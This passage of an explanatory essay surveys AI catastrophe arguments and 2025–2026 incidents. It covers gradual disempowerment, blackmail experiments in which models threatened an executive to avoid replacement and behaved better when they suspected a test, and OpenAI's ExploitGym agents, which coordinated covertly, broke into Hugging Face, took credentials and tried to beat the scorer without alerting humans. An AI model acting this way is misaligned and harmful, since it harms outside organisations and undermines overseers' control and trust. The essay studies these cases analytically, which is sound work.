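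He thinks the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying, and that people could reasonably argue about whether the AI systems' purposes were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. This makes the scenario hard to test, because a city's misleading crime figures might be an early sign of the process or might just be the result of bad policing.

### Why institutions serve people

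*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives a more general account. Institutions serve people's interests partly because of laws and elections, and partly because they need people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out its orders. If AI can replace all of them, institutions will have less reason to do what people want.

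In the economy, companies replace workers because AI is cheaper, and a company that refuses may lose to its rivals. As wages disappear, people's spending matters less and they have less say in economic decisions. Chin models this as a chain in which AI comes into wide use, people lose the jobs that supported them, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. Chin concludes that much of the protection has to come late in the chain, from managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

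In culture, AI systems produce more and more of what people read and watch, and can exploit people's psychological weaknesses. A less obvious danger is that if AI did the work, a culture could flourish while its members did badly. Until now, a culture had to keep its members alive and productive or die out with them. A mostly sceptical critic praises this argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*.

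To show how citizens could lose influence over the state, Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on income such as oil. Their governments depend less on taxing citizens, so they have less need to listen to them. AI could put many governments in that position and also give them new ways to influence what citizens think. Citizens don't always lose their influence this way. Norway has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and remains a democracy, though its democracy was well established before the oil arrived, and Norwegians still staffed the government and the army.

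Losses in one area can cause losses in the others. Workers who are no longer needed can't threaten to strike, so politicians have less reason to protect them. AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying and media, which may make it seem normal to hand more decisions to AI. New laws can then make it easier to replace more people. In principle the same connections could protect people, since voters could tax AI companies and use the money to support workers and independent media. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to work against this, because a company or country that keeps people in charge for their own sake may be slower and pay more.

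They conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough, because a company's system could do what the company wanted while the company gradually stopped serving people. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process. They warn that it could end in extinction, because people need a large share of the world's resources to live well and might lose their claim to it.

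### Small harms and a final shock

Slow damage might instead end in a sudden collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe comes from one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative one, smaller harms from many AI systems weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes a collapse that people can't undo.

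Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have ruined public debate, and governments watch almost everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack causes blackouts across three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of news turn on each other. Governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

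A simple calculation shows what the argument needs. Suppose a society can absorb a shock of size 10. Each year, harms from AI reduce this capacity by 1 and repairs restore 0.8. After 30 years the capacity is

10 − 30 × (1 − 0.8) = 4

People can no longer absorb a shock of size 5, though they once could. If repairs had restored the full 1 each year, their capacity would still be 10. So capacity falls this far only if damage outpaces repair for decades. Kasirzadeh assumes this in her scenario and recommends computer simulations to test and refine the hypothesis.

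The trigger in her story is also severe, since blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. To the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, she replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected. She cites COVID-19, when a health crisis in one region soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread worldwide, but economies and supply chains largely recovered from it, so a permanent collapse would need some further cause.

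In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, people could lose their say in how society is run without a collapse, while the lights stay on and the shops stay full. But Kulveit and colleagues also have to explain why people couldn't take back control later.

### A right to withdraw that nobody can use

Handing decisions to AI does not in itself permanently disempower people. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may keep effective decision rights, alternatives they can switch to and institutions that can revise the arrangement. But an organisation can lose its alternatives while its legal rights remain unchanged.

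A hypothetical city housing office receives 30,000 benefit claims a month and has 400 caseworkers, who decide 75 claims each. The city buys an AI system to decide the claims, under a contract it can cancel with 90 days' notice. The system works well, so the office stops replacing caseworkers who leave. Six years later, 40 remain, and they no longer review the system's decisions closely. Barrett and colleagues report that the literature calls this passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight, as opposed to active loss of control, in which an AI undermines it. The city's councillors then discover that the system has begun to reject claims from families whose circumstances take a long time to check.

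The councillors have the right to cancel the system. But without it, 40 caseworkers could decide only 3,000 claims a month, and 27,000 families would get no answer. Suppose training a caseworker takes nine months, and an experienced caseworker can train three people at a time if she does nothing else. The office could have 160 caseworkers after nine months and the 400 it needs after eighteen. Until then, the city would have to keep using a system it no longer trusted or leave most families waiting.

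A repair that takes eighteen months is slow and expensive, but still possible. After another fifteen years, it would be much harder. By then the last caseworkers have retired, and other cities have bought similar systems, so there is nobody to hire. The rules have grown to include thousands of exceptions that no living person has ever applied. Replacing the system would also mean paying 400 salaries of 50,000 dollars again, a total of 20 million dollars a year that the city has long since used to lower its taxes. Taxpayers like the lower bills, and the finance director was promoted because of them. Many of the people who would have to approve the change would lose by it.

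Even then, the city could write simpler rules and start again with inexperienced staff. People have relearned lost skills from books before, and AI tutors might help them do it faster. Lost skills and high costs are therefore more likely to delay recovery than to prevent it forever. The loss would be permanent only if something kept stopping people from trying to regain control, or defeated them when they tried.

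Competition might stop people from withdrawing AI. A city can rebuild its housing office without worrying that another city will invade, but a country that withdrew AI from its army or factories could fall behind countries that did not. The AI systems might also resist. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano says that people would have no other options and that the AI systems, which would by then be collectively much more powerful, could stop them from rolling the changes back. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he says that the most likely dangerous future is one in which very few humans understand the most important domains.

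If AI systems could and would stop people from changing course, a slow loss of control would end in much the same place as a sudden takeover. The argument that competition would keep people from changing course is more distinctive, because it could hold even if every system obeyed its owner. It is also less certain, since countries sometimes agree to limit their rivalries.

### Would people notice and resist?

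*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow danger is easier to deal with than a sudden one, because people would understand it much better once it had begun and would have more reason to act as they lost more power. It therefore suggests leaving most of the work until later.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also thinks that people would fight back. He objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse, so the societies they describe slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that people in real societies interpret what is happening to them, form movements and come into conflict. He thinks fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank when its customers rush to withdraw their money. He calls this kind of upheaval a "social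 singularity".

Jedlička is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of the accumulative path includes partial recoveries. He is right that her account leaves out organised resistance, and any forecast that does so is probably too pessimistic. But he argues conceptually and doesn't estimate how strong the resistance would be. He also lists path dependence and lock-in, in which early choices make later changes harder, among the social mechanisms, and these could work against the people who resist.

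People also need some power in order to resist. A strike works because an employer needs its workers, and a mutiny works because a government needs its soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove these kinds of dependence. People could still vote, but they would have fewer ways to make a government accept losing an election. So extra time helps most if people use it early. However, Christiano thinks the period in which people could still change course might look quite brief from outside.

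### Owners, officials and honest advisers

The critic also doubts that everyone would lose power. If human labour became worthless, the people who owned companies and land would still receive income, and AI systems could invest it for them. Governments could tax the AI systems' earnings. People with money would decide which cultural products succeeded, and others would copy those who were visibly flourishing. Leaders of the main countries and AI companies could ask truthful, superintelligent advisers whether they were about to lose control, and there would be few enough leaders to coordinate. The critic guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

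This is a strong argument against the claim that everyone would lose influence. But it gives people who own nothing little reason to expect to keep theirs, and the critic accepts that competition could disempower most of humanity without anyone seizing power. Defenders of the thesis add that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that a government's AI systems might serve the institution instead of the person nominally in charge. British tax officials, for example, still collect revenue in the king's name, though he doesn't decide how the government spends it. However, English kings noticed that they were losing power. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him in 1649.

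Aligned AI might also help to reverse the drift. The critic points out that people could benefit from handing decisions to a system wiser and less selfish than they are. If systems were fairly well aligned, people could use millions of them to improve alignment further, so a world of mildly misaligned AI might not last long.

But people have to want that help. The critic imagines about twenty leading AI companies whose customers choose systems that flatter them and play down long-term danger. The few people who insist on honest advice use AI less and lose ground to everyone else. Some people come to think it only fair that AI systems spend resources on their own goals. The critic found this version more convincing than expected. It doesn't require hostile AI, but it does require AI that isn't fully honest with its users.

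### Powers that people took back

People have handed over important decisions to markets and bureaucracies that no individual controls, and have later taken some of them back. After the crash of 1929, the US government began to insure bank deposits and regulate the sale of shares. Most people still can't stop depending on markets for their food, but they don't usually consider themselves disempowered, because they can change the rules that markets follow. People might likewise come to depend on AI and still be able to change the rules it follows.

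But markets and bureaucracies are made up of people, who can strike, leak documents or change their minds. The banks of the 1930s also needed the government's help to survive. Past reforms are therefore weaker evidence about institutions that could run without human workers.

Some people question whether a slow loss of power would be bad at all. In a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett points out that the industrial revolution reduced the influence of the aristocracy, which people don't generally regret. But those aristocrats still lived among people who shared most of their needs, and their grandchildren could enter business or stand for election. If humanity permanently lost its influence, people would have to rely on AI systems and the institutions they ran to keep treating them well, and could do nothing if the treatment got worse.

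## Evidence on intent: what AI systems were doing when they caused harm

No AI system has caused a catastrophe, so nobody can examine what such a system was trying to do. But AI agents have caused smaller real harms, and investigators have read the reasoning that some of these agents wrote at the time. Researchers have also set up experiments in which a model can reach its goal only by hurting someone.

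### Blackmail at a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on 16 models from several developers. In the best-known experiment, an AI agent handled email for a fictional company and was instructed to pursue a particular business goal. It learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. The agent could send email without approval, and nobody had suggested blackmail to it.

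In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed an executive over an affair in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. When Anthropic varied the pressure on the agents, either a threat of replacement or a conflict over the agent's goal could be enough on its own to produce harmful behaviour. Agents told not to do such things did them less often, but some still did.

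*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints a passage in which Anthropic concluded that the behaviour came "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning". If so, the agent chose blackmail as a means to an end. It needed no grudge against the executive, who was in the way, as the argument from instrumental convergence would predict.

The experiment has serious limits. Anthropic put the affair and the replacement plan side by side in a small inbox and left the agent few milder options. A model trained on thousands of thrillers might simply continue the familiar plot. One result counts against this explanation. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in under 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. If the model were acting out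 a story, it would have no obvious reason to behave better once it noticed the story was invented. The result fits a model that behaves better when it suspects someone is checking, although what a model writes about its beliefs is not a reliable guide to them.

Anthropic has since reported that its newer models almost never blackmail anyone in this test. That is encouraging, but the scenario is now famous and newer models are better at spotting tests. A developer can also train a model out of one kind of misconduct without affecting other kinds. The incidents of 2026 mostly involved hacking, which the blackmail test doesn't cover.

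### Consistent errors and erratic ones

The blackmailing agents seemed single-minded. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether highly capable models will usually fail like that, by systematically pursuing goals nobody intended, or will fail by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. They gave models the same tasks many times and split the errors into bias, which recurs in every run, and variance, which changes from run to run. In the simplest version,

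average squared error = bias² + variance

and error-incoherence is the share of the total that comes from variance.

Suppose a hospital needs 100 boxes of a drug. An agent that orders 120 every time has a squared error of 400, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. An agent that orders 80 on half the runs and 120 on the others has the same average squared error, but its orders average 100, so all of the error is variance and its incoherence is 1. An agent that alternates between 110 and 130 has a squared bias of 400 and a variance of 100, so variance makes up 100/500 of its error and its incoherence is 0.2. The agent that always orders 120 behaves as if it had the wrong target, while the one that orders either 80 or 120 shows little sign of having a target.

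Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting, across every task and frontier model they measured. The effect of model size varied by experiment, with larger models tending to fail more consistently on easy questions, but this difference faded or reversed on hard ones. The researchers concluded that making models larger is unlikely to remove incoherence by itself, and expected future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

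Critics replied that erratic results don't show the absence of a goal. A burglar who tries a different window every night will get into some houses and not others, but he wants the same thing each time. Incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model improves. If the agent that alternates between 110 and 130 boxes cut its squared bias from 400 to 25 and kept its variance at 100, its total error would fall from 500 to 125, but its incoherence would rise from 0.2 to 0.8. Also, most of the tasks were questions or coding problems, in which a model had little to gain by misbehaving.

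The study is useful evidence that not every failure of a capable model reveals a hidden plan. It is weaker evidence about agents that work for days with tools, share a purpose and can gain something by breaking rules, such as OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent must break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full abilities. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model the company had trained to be highly persistent. About 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with more safeguards.

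OpenAI set out the sequence in a technical report the following month:

- **12 May:** In a training run, an agent that can't reach a file it needs leaves a note asking other agents for it. Others soon find the notes and write their own.
- **26 May:** Agents get onto the internet without permission. Around this time an internal team sees some of the activity.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and decide they don't need to stop it.
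- **4 July:** The agents' activity crashes a shared software service. OpenAI takes the service offline, rebuilds it and resumes its cyber tests on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents set up a new message board and get back onto the internet.
- **10 July:** An agent finds 14 Hugging Face login credentials that their owners had accidentally exposed online, and shares them.
- **11–13 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems.
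- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the intrusion.
- **19–20 July:** An alert about the agents' activity inside OpenAI leads the company to connect them with the intrusion. It goes public the next day.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI. Hugging Face had shut them out by 13 July, but OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to work out that its own agents were responsible.

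Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents were trying to achieve. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

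Many of these agents had tasks that no one could complete as instructed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the message board. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says the agents took less than four hours to find a way to produce the right flag for any task without doing it.

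But the agents had read the research paper behind the test, and concluded that an automated scorer would check their records and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. They hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 cited getting information about the scorer, or access to it, as a reason. 89 cited finding solutions or other agents' records, and 66 had a broader interest in shared computers or credentials. Wijk and colleagues judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer.

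Agents attacked another company to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include. They had already held correct answers for days.

### What the agents knew and held back from

The agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. One noted that attacking outside infrastructure was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

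Some agents refused to take part. Others joined the campaign of break-ins but set surprising limits on what they would do. One, which had access to a stranger's email account, considered sending the owner of a private dataset a polite email asking for access. It dropped the plan after another agent on the message board vetoed it as manipulation. Another agent had a key that would have let it restart or delete some of Hugging Face's machines, but decided not to do either.

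The agents do not appear to have acted out of malice. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The attack was still deliberate under the AI Risk Repository's definition, because the agents expected to get into systems where they had no right to be and went ahead. It was also a case of misalignment, because OpenAI had asked for flags obtained in a particular way and the agents pursued a passing score by any route they could find.

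OpenAI traces part of this to training. In a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly tried to look for hidden files or probe the limits of their tools, and the training process then rewarded these attempts. The company says that the agents' persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, their unauthorised communication, and their readiness to take on one another's goals also contributed. In one exchange, an agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authority to do so. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation.

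The evidence on whether the agents wanted power is mixed. OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group, as Bostrom and Omohundro would expect. But they seem to have valued this access mostly as a way to beat the test. One leading coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the practice programs. When other agents found no connection, the coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack.

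The agents also did not consistently try to keep themselves running. Several volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, because the results might help the others. Some had already concluded that they couldn't pass, so they had little to lose, but an agent with a strong goal of surviving still would not have volunteered.

The attack also fits the prediction in *The Hot Mess of AI* rather badly. *The Hot Mess of AI* found the most erratic failures when models used a great deal of reasoning, and OpenAI says that agents using enormous amounts of reasoning drove the incident. Yet more than 90 per cent of the agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack joined it, and they continued for days. Agents also overwrote each other's work, crashed their own machines and argued over who was in charge, and their shared belief about the scorer was wrong from the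 beginning. They pursued a fairly consistent aim, often incompetently, and a single measure of coherence can't capture both facts.

The evidence about these reasons has several limits. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators did not have time to check the counts of reasons in detail. They also could not run new tests on the research model, and their agreement with OpenAI limited them to seven questions about a period the company had chosen. A model's written reasoning may also leave out some of what causes its behaviour.

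### Other tests that reached real targets

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own cyber tests for similar behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 runs and found three cases in which its models had hacked into outside organisations. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

This time, Anthropic blamed a "configuration error" that had accidentally connected the tests to the open internet, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026). The models were told to break into simulated computers in a contest much like ExploitGym. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* says that all three models assumed they were still inside a simulation when they reached real systems.

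The earliest case dated from April, about three months before anyone at Anthropic knew about it. The company began its review on 23 July, had identified all three cases by the next day and told the organisations on 27 July. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion.

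These cases closely match Leveson's account of accidents, since the models acted on false beliefs about what they were attacking. They hacked deliberately, but their stated beliefs suggest they did not intend to harm real organisations. Better goals would not have been enough to prevent the harm, because Anthropic had asked the models to break into a simulated computer. The models might have prevented it by checking whether their targets were real.

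The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident the same week, which it disclosed on 4 August. It ran 122 attempts at a cybersecurity challenge on several models between 25 and 28 July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that in 10 of them, an agent acted without authorisation against real people or organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and began to investigate within an hour, according to Cyber Daily. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the institute as saying that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real harm.

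AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, so the setup was not a misconfiguration. Out-Law, a legal news service, adds that the institute had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. That partly explains the agents' behaviour, but an agent shouldn't usually need an explicit warning to stay within the bounds of a test. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute also saw signs of what it called "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", which were more severe than it had expected.

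*New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed a similar case in early August, in which one of its models got around another company's digital security.

### An attack that people wanted

In 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 companies and government agencies around the world. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and thought the Chinese state very probably sponsored it.

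The hackers chose the targets and decided what to do with the results. Claude did most of the work in between, 80 to 90 per cent by Anthropic's estimate, and the hackers stepped in at only a few important decisions in each operation. They had misled Claude into treating the work as legitimate security testing. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes hindered the hackers by claiming to have found login details that didn't work.

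This is the division of labour that the misuse argument describes. The people who had Claude attack these organisations wanted secrets, so even here harm was probably a means rather than an end. But they did want to break in and stay hidden. If a safeguard had blocked one route, they could have come back with another lie or another model. OpenAI's agents were also persistent, but only while the company kept running them.

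In both the espionage campaign and Anthropic's own tests, Claude attacked real organisations under a false impression of what it was doing. Hackers created that impression in the campaign, and a configuration error created it in the tests. A model that verified whether it had permission to attack a target, without relying on the word of whoever gave it the task, would therefore be safer against both accidents and spies.

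### What contributed to each case

The table separates four possible contributions. "Excess permissions" means access that the people running the system granted beyond what the task needed, so it excludes access that agents took for themselves.

| Case | Misaligned aim | Misconfigured environment | Excess permissions | Human instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes. They tried to beat the scorer and knew they were out of scope | Yes. Impossible tasks, and isolation with unknown flaws | Not the main cause. Agents had the access they needed to install software, and took the rest | To hack a practice program, by one route only |
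| Claude models at three organisations, from April 2026 | Not clear. They took the targets for simulations | Yes. Accidental internet access | Yes, through the same error | To hack simulated computers |
| Agents in AISI's tests, July 2026 | Probably. They went beyond the challenge | No. The access was deliberate | Arguably. Open internet with few limits | To solve a challenge, with no explicit limits online |
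| GTG-1002, 2025 | No sign of one | No | Not the main cause | Yes. People ordered the attacks |

Every row includes an instruction to hack something or solve a hacking problem. The three cases from 2026 all arose in tests that invited an attack, with some safeguards off in at least two of them, so they are a poor guide to what the same models do in an office. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

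The figures also depend heavily on what the agents could access. Anthropic found three incidents in more than 141,000 runs, while AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. AISI had given its agents the open internet, whereas most of Anthropic's runs probably had no route to a real target, so the difference in rates does not mean that AISI's agents behaved thousands of times worse. Other companies may also have had incidents that nobody has found, since Anthropic looked for them only after OpenAI's disclosure and most of the victims had noticed nothing.

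Despite these limits, the cases show that AI systems have done real, unauthorised harm to outside organisations without any sign of malice in the systems or the people running them. In the Hugging Face case, the harm came from the competent pursuit of another goal. In Anthropic's three cases, it came from accidents in systems where the model did roughly what its developers had asked. Before these cases, people who think catastrophe needs no ill intent relied on thought experiments and industrial history to illustrate both kinds of harm.

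The cases give much less support to the rest of their argument. Nothing in them shows a goal of gaining power that would last from one task to the next. None was irreversible or came close to a catastrophe. Hugging Face lost private data and some of its staff's time, and it shut the agents out within three days. People who think the worst outcomes require intent can fairly say that these agents had no interest in doing greater damage and that at least one held back from it. But nobody has tested whether the agents would have stopped if a passing score had required greater damage.

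### What would settle the question

According to The Decoder, METR had called for independent researchers to investigate, among other questions, whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse in different circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. The inquiry at OpenAI covered neither question. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

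Researchers could answer some of these questions by rerunning the incident in a sealed copy of the same environment with one thing changed. They could give the agents tasks they can solve, or a way to report that a task is impossible. If the break-ins stopped, impossible tasks and the lack of a way to report them were a large part of the cause, and developers could fix both. If agents with easy tasks still went looking for credentials, the cause would have to be what training had taught them to pursue. Researchers could also increase the harm to other people step by step, from reading a private file to shutting down a simulated hospital, and see at what point the agents refused.

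The most direct test of whether agents have a goal of gaining power would be to let them pass a task, make sure they know they have passed, and leave them running with their access intact. An agent that only wanted the score should then stop, so one that kept collecting access would be much more worrying, particularly if it did so after many unrelated tasks. The July incident can't provide this evidence because all eleven agents that investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped running by early on 12 July, probably before handing in an answer. The investigators could not determine why they stopped.

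## What makes a harm impossible to undo

A single break-in can do some damage that people can repair and some that they can't. Hugging Face shut OpenAI's agents out within three days, and a company in its position can replace stolen passwords. But it can't easily make private code secret again, because it would have to know that nobody still had a copy.

### A state with no way out

Suppose the medicine company's order records are always in one of three states: they are intact, an agent has deleted the live records but a backup survives, or everything is gone. The table gives the chance of each state next month, given the state this month.

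| This month | Intact next month | Deleted, backup survives | Gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Deleted, backup survives | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| Gone | 0% | 0% | 100% |

"Gone" is an absorbing state, because the chance of leaving it is zero. If a backup survives the deletion, though, the company restores the records within a month 96 per cent of the time.

The records stay intact for an average of ten months before a deletion, and the company then takes a month to restore them or lose them permanently. Each cycle lasts eleven months on average, and one in 25 ends in permanent loss, so the records last an average of 25 × 11 = 275 months, or about 23 years.

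If the company retrained its agent so that deletions became ten times rarer, the records would last about 210 years on average. They would last slightly longer, about 229 years, if the company instead left the agent alone and made the backups ten times less likely to fail.

### Adding up the risk

Even 229 years is only an average, and if the chances never change, the records will certainly be gone in the end. Whether a loss is certain in the long run depends on how the risk changes over time. If r₁ is the risk of permanent loss in the first year, r₂ the risk in the second, and so on, the chance of surviving n years is

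(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

Each year's risk is the chance of loss in that year if no loss has come before, so the formula holds even if the years are not independent.

At a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 4 in 100,000. If the risk instead starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, to 0.9 per cent, then 0.81 per cent and so on, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 90 per cent.

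The difference comes from the sum of the risks. When r is small, 1 − r is very close to e⁻ʳ, so the chance of survival is close to

e^−(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

If the risk of extinction stays at 1 per cent a year, it adds up to 1 over a century, and the chance of surviving that century is e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent. The sum keeps growing for as long as the risk lasts. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the sum never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 90 per cent. People have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the sum of all future risks is finite.

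A falling risk does not always prevent eventual loss. If the risk is 1 per cent in the first year, half of 1 per cent in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third and so on, the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit, and loss is certain in the end. But the sum grows so slowly that the chance of surviving a million years is still about 87 per cent.

If the risk falls by a tenth each year, about 65 per cent of the total risk comes in the first ten years, so precautions would do the most good then. But risks don't fall by themselves, and one of the main reasons to expect them to fall is that people learn from experience.

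### Why trial and error fails around traps

In learning theory, a trap is a state or group of states that an agent can't leave. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. An agent has two possible actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and nothing indicates which is which. The agent can find out only by taking one of them, and by then it can't switch to the other.

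Most research on learning agents assumes that there are no traps. This assumption, called ergodicity, means that an agent can get from any state to any other if it acts suitably. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) informally describe an ergodic world as one where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They point out that the assumption is false for most physical machines. For example, a robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly can't recover by itself.

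An alternative is to let the agent explore only in ways that leave it able to return to its starting point. The designer sets a safety level, say 99 per cent, and the agent may follow a plan only if it would have at least that chance of getting back whenever somebody recalled it. Skiers follow a similar rule when they avoid a valley that has no lift.

The rule is hard to state correctly. The same action can belong to a safe plan or an unsafe one, depending on how often the agent repeats it and what it does next, so banning dangerous actions doesn't work. The agent also needs to know which way back will work, not just that one exists. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, the agent is certain that it could return by one of two routes but doesn't know which, so they count setting out as unsafe.

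They also prove that deciding whether any sufficiently safe plan exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case. They therefore use a stricter test that a computer can check efficiently. This test sometimes rejects safe plans, so the agent may explore less than it could. In their experiments, including one on simulated Martian terrain, the method still explored better than ordinary methods, because those got stuck. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) develops the idea for a rover exploring unmapped terrain. The rover works outwards from places it already knows to be safe, and the method needs less computing.

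A fixed safety level leaves the same risk each time people rely on it, so the total risk grows with repeated use. If an agent made 100 separate trips, each with a 99 per cent chance of getting home, it would have a 37 per cent chance of returning from all of them.

### The curious agent

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves more generally that an agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal will, with probability 1, be destroyed or incapacitated. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any environment a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. This standard is lenient, since an agent that has fallen into a trap meets it easily because nothing it could do there would help.

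The proof relies on the fact that the agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance. Suppose it has tried some sequence of actions a thousand times and gained nothing. Some possible environment looks exactly like the real one so far, but gives the highest possible reward forever if the agent tries the sequence once more. An agent that gave up would do badly in that environment, so it must keep trying. The same reasoning applies to every sequence of actions that a computer could specify, so the agent has to keep trying all of them forever.

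If each attempt at one of those sequences has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, the agent has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 5,000 attempts. It can escape destruction only if the means of destroying itself are no longer available. Cohen and colleagues call that incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose many abilities before it became unable to harm itself.

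One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he would never know. Unlike a sensible child, an asymptotically optimal agent can't leave such a question untested.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent must be able to do well in every computable environment, so nobody has told it that some are impossible.
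- Nobody resets the environment after a disaster.
- In the real environment, no course of action brings nearly the highest possible reward forever. If one did, the agent could settle on it and stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues call this the "No Heaven" assumption, and add that the asymptotically optimal agents invented so far come to grief even without it.

The result covers any event, so an agent of this kind would also eventually cause any harm to bystanders that it remained able to cause. But the result doesn't give a date, and no developer has to build such an agent. Cohen and colleagues mention AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs the likely benefit of each experiment against its downside and may at some point stop exploring, which they think is reasonable. The theorem shows that no learner, however clever, can both learn everything by experience and reliably avoid traps, but it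 is not a forecast about commercial AI systems.

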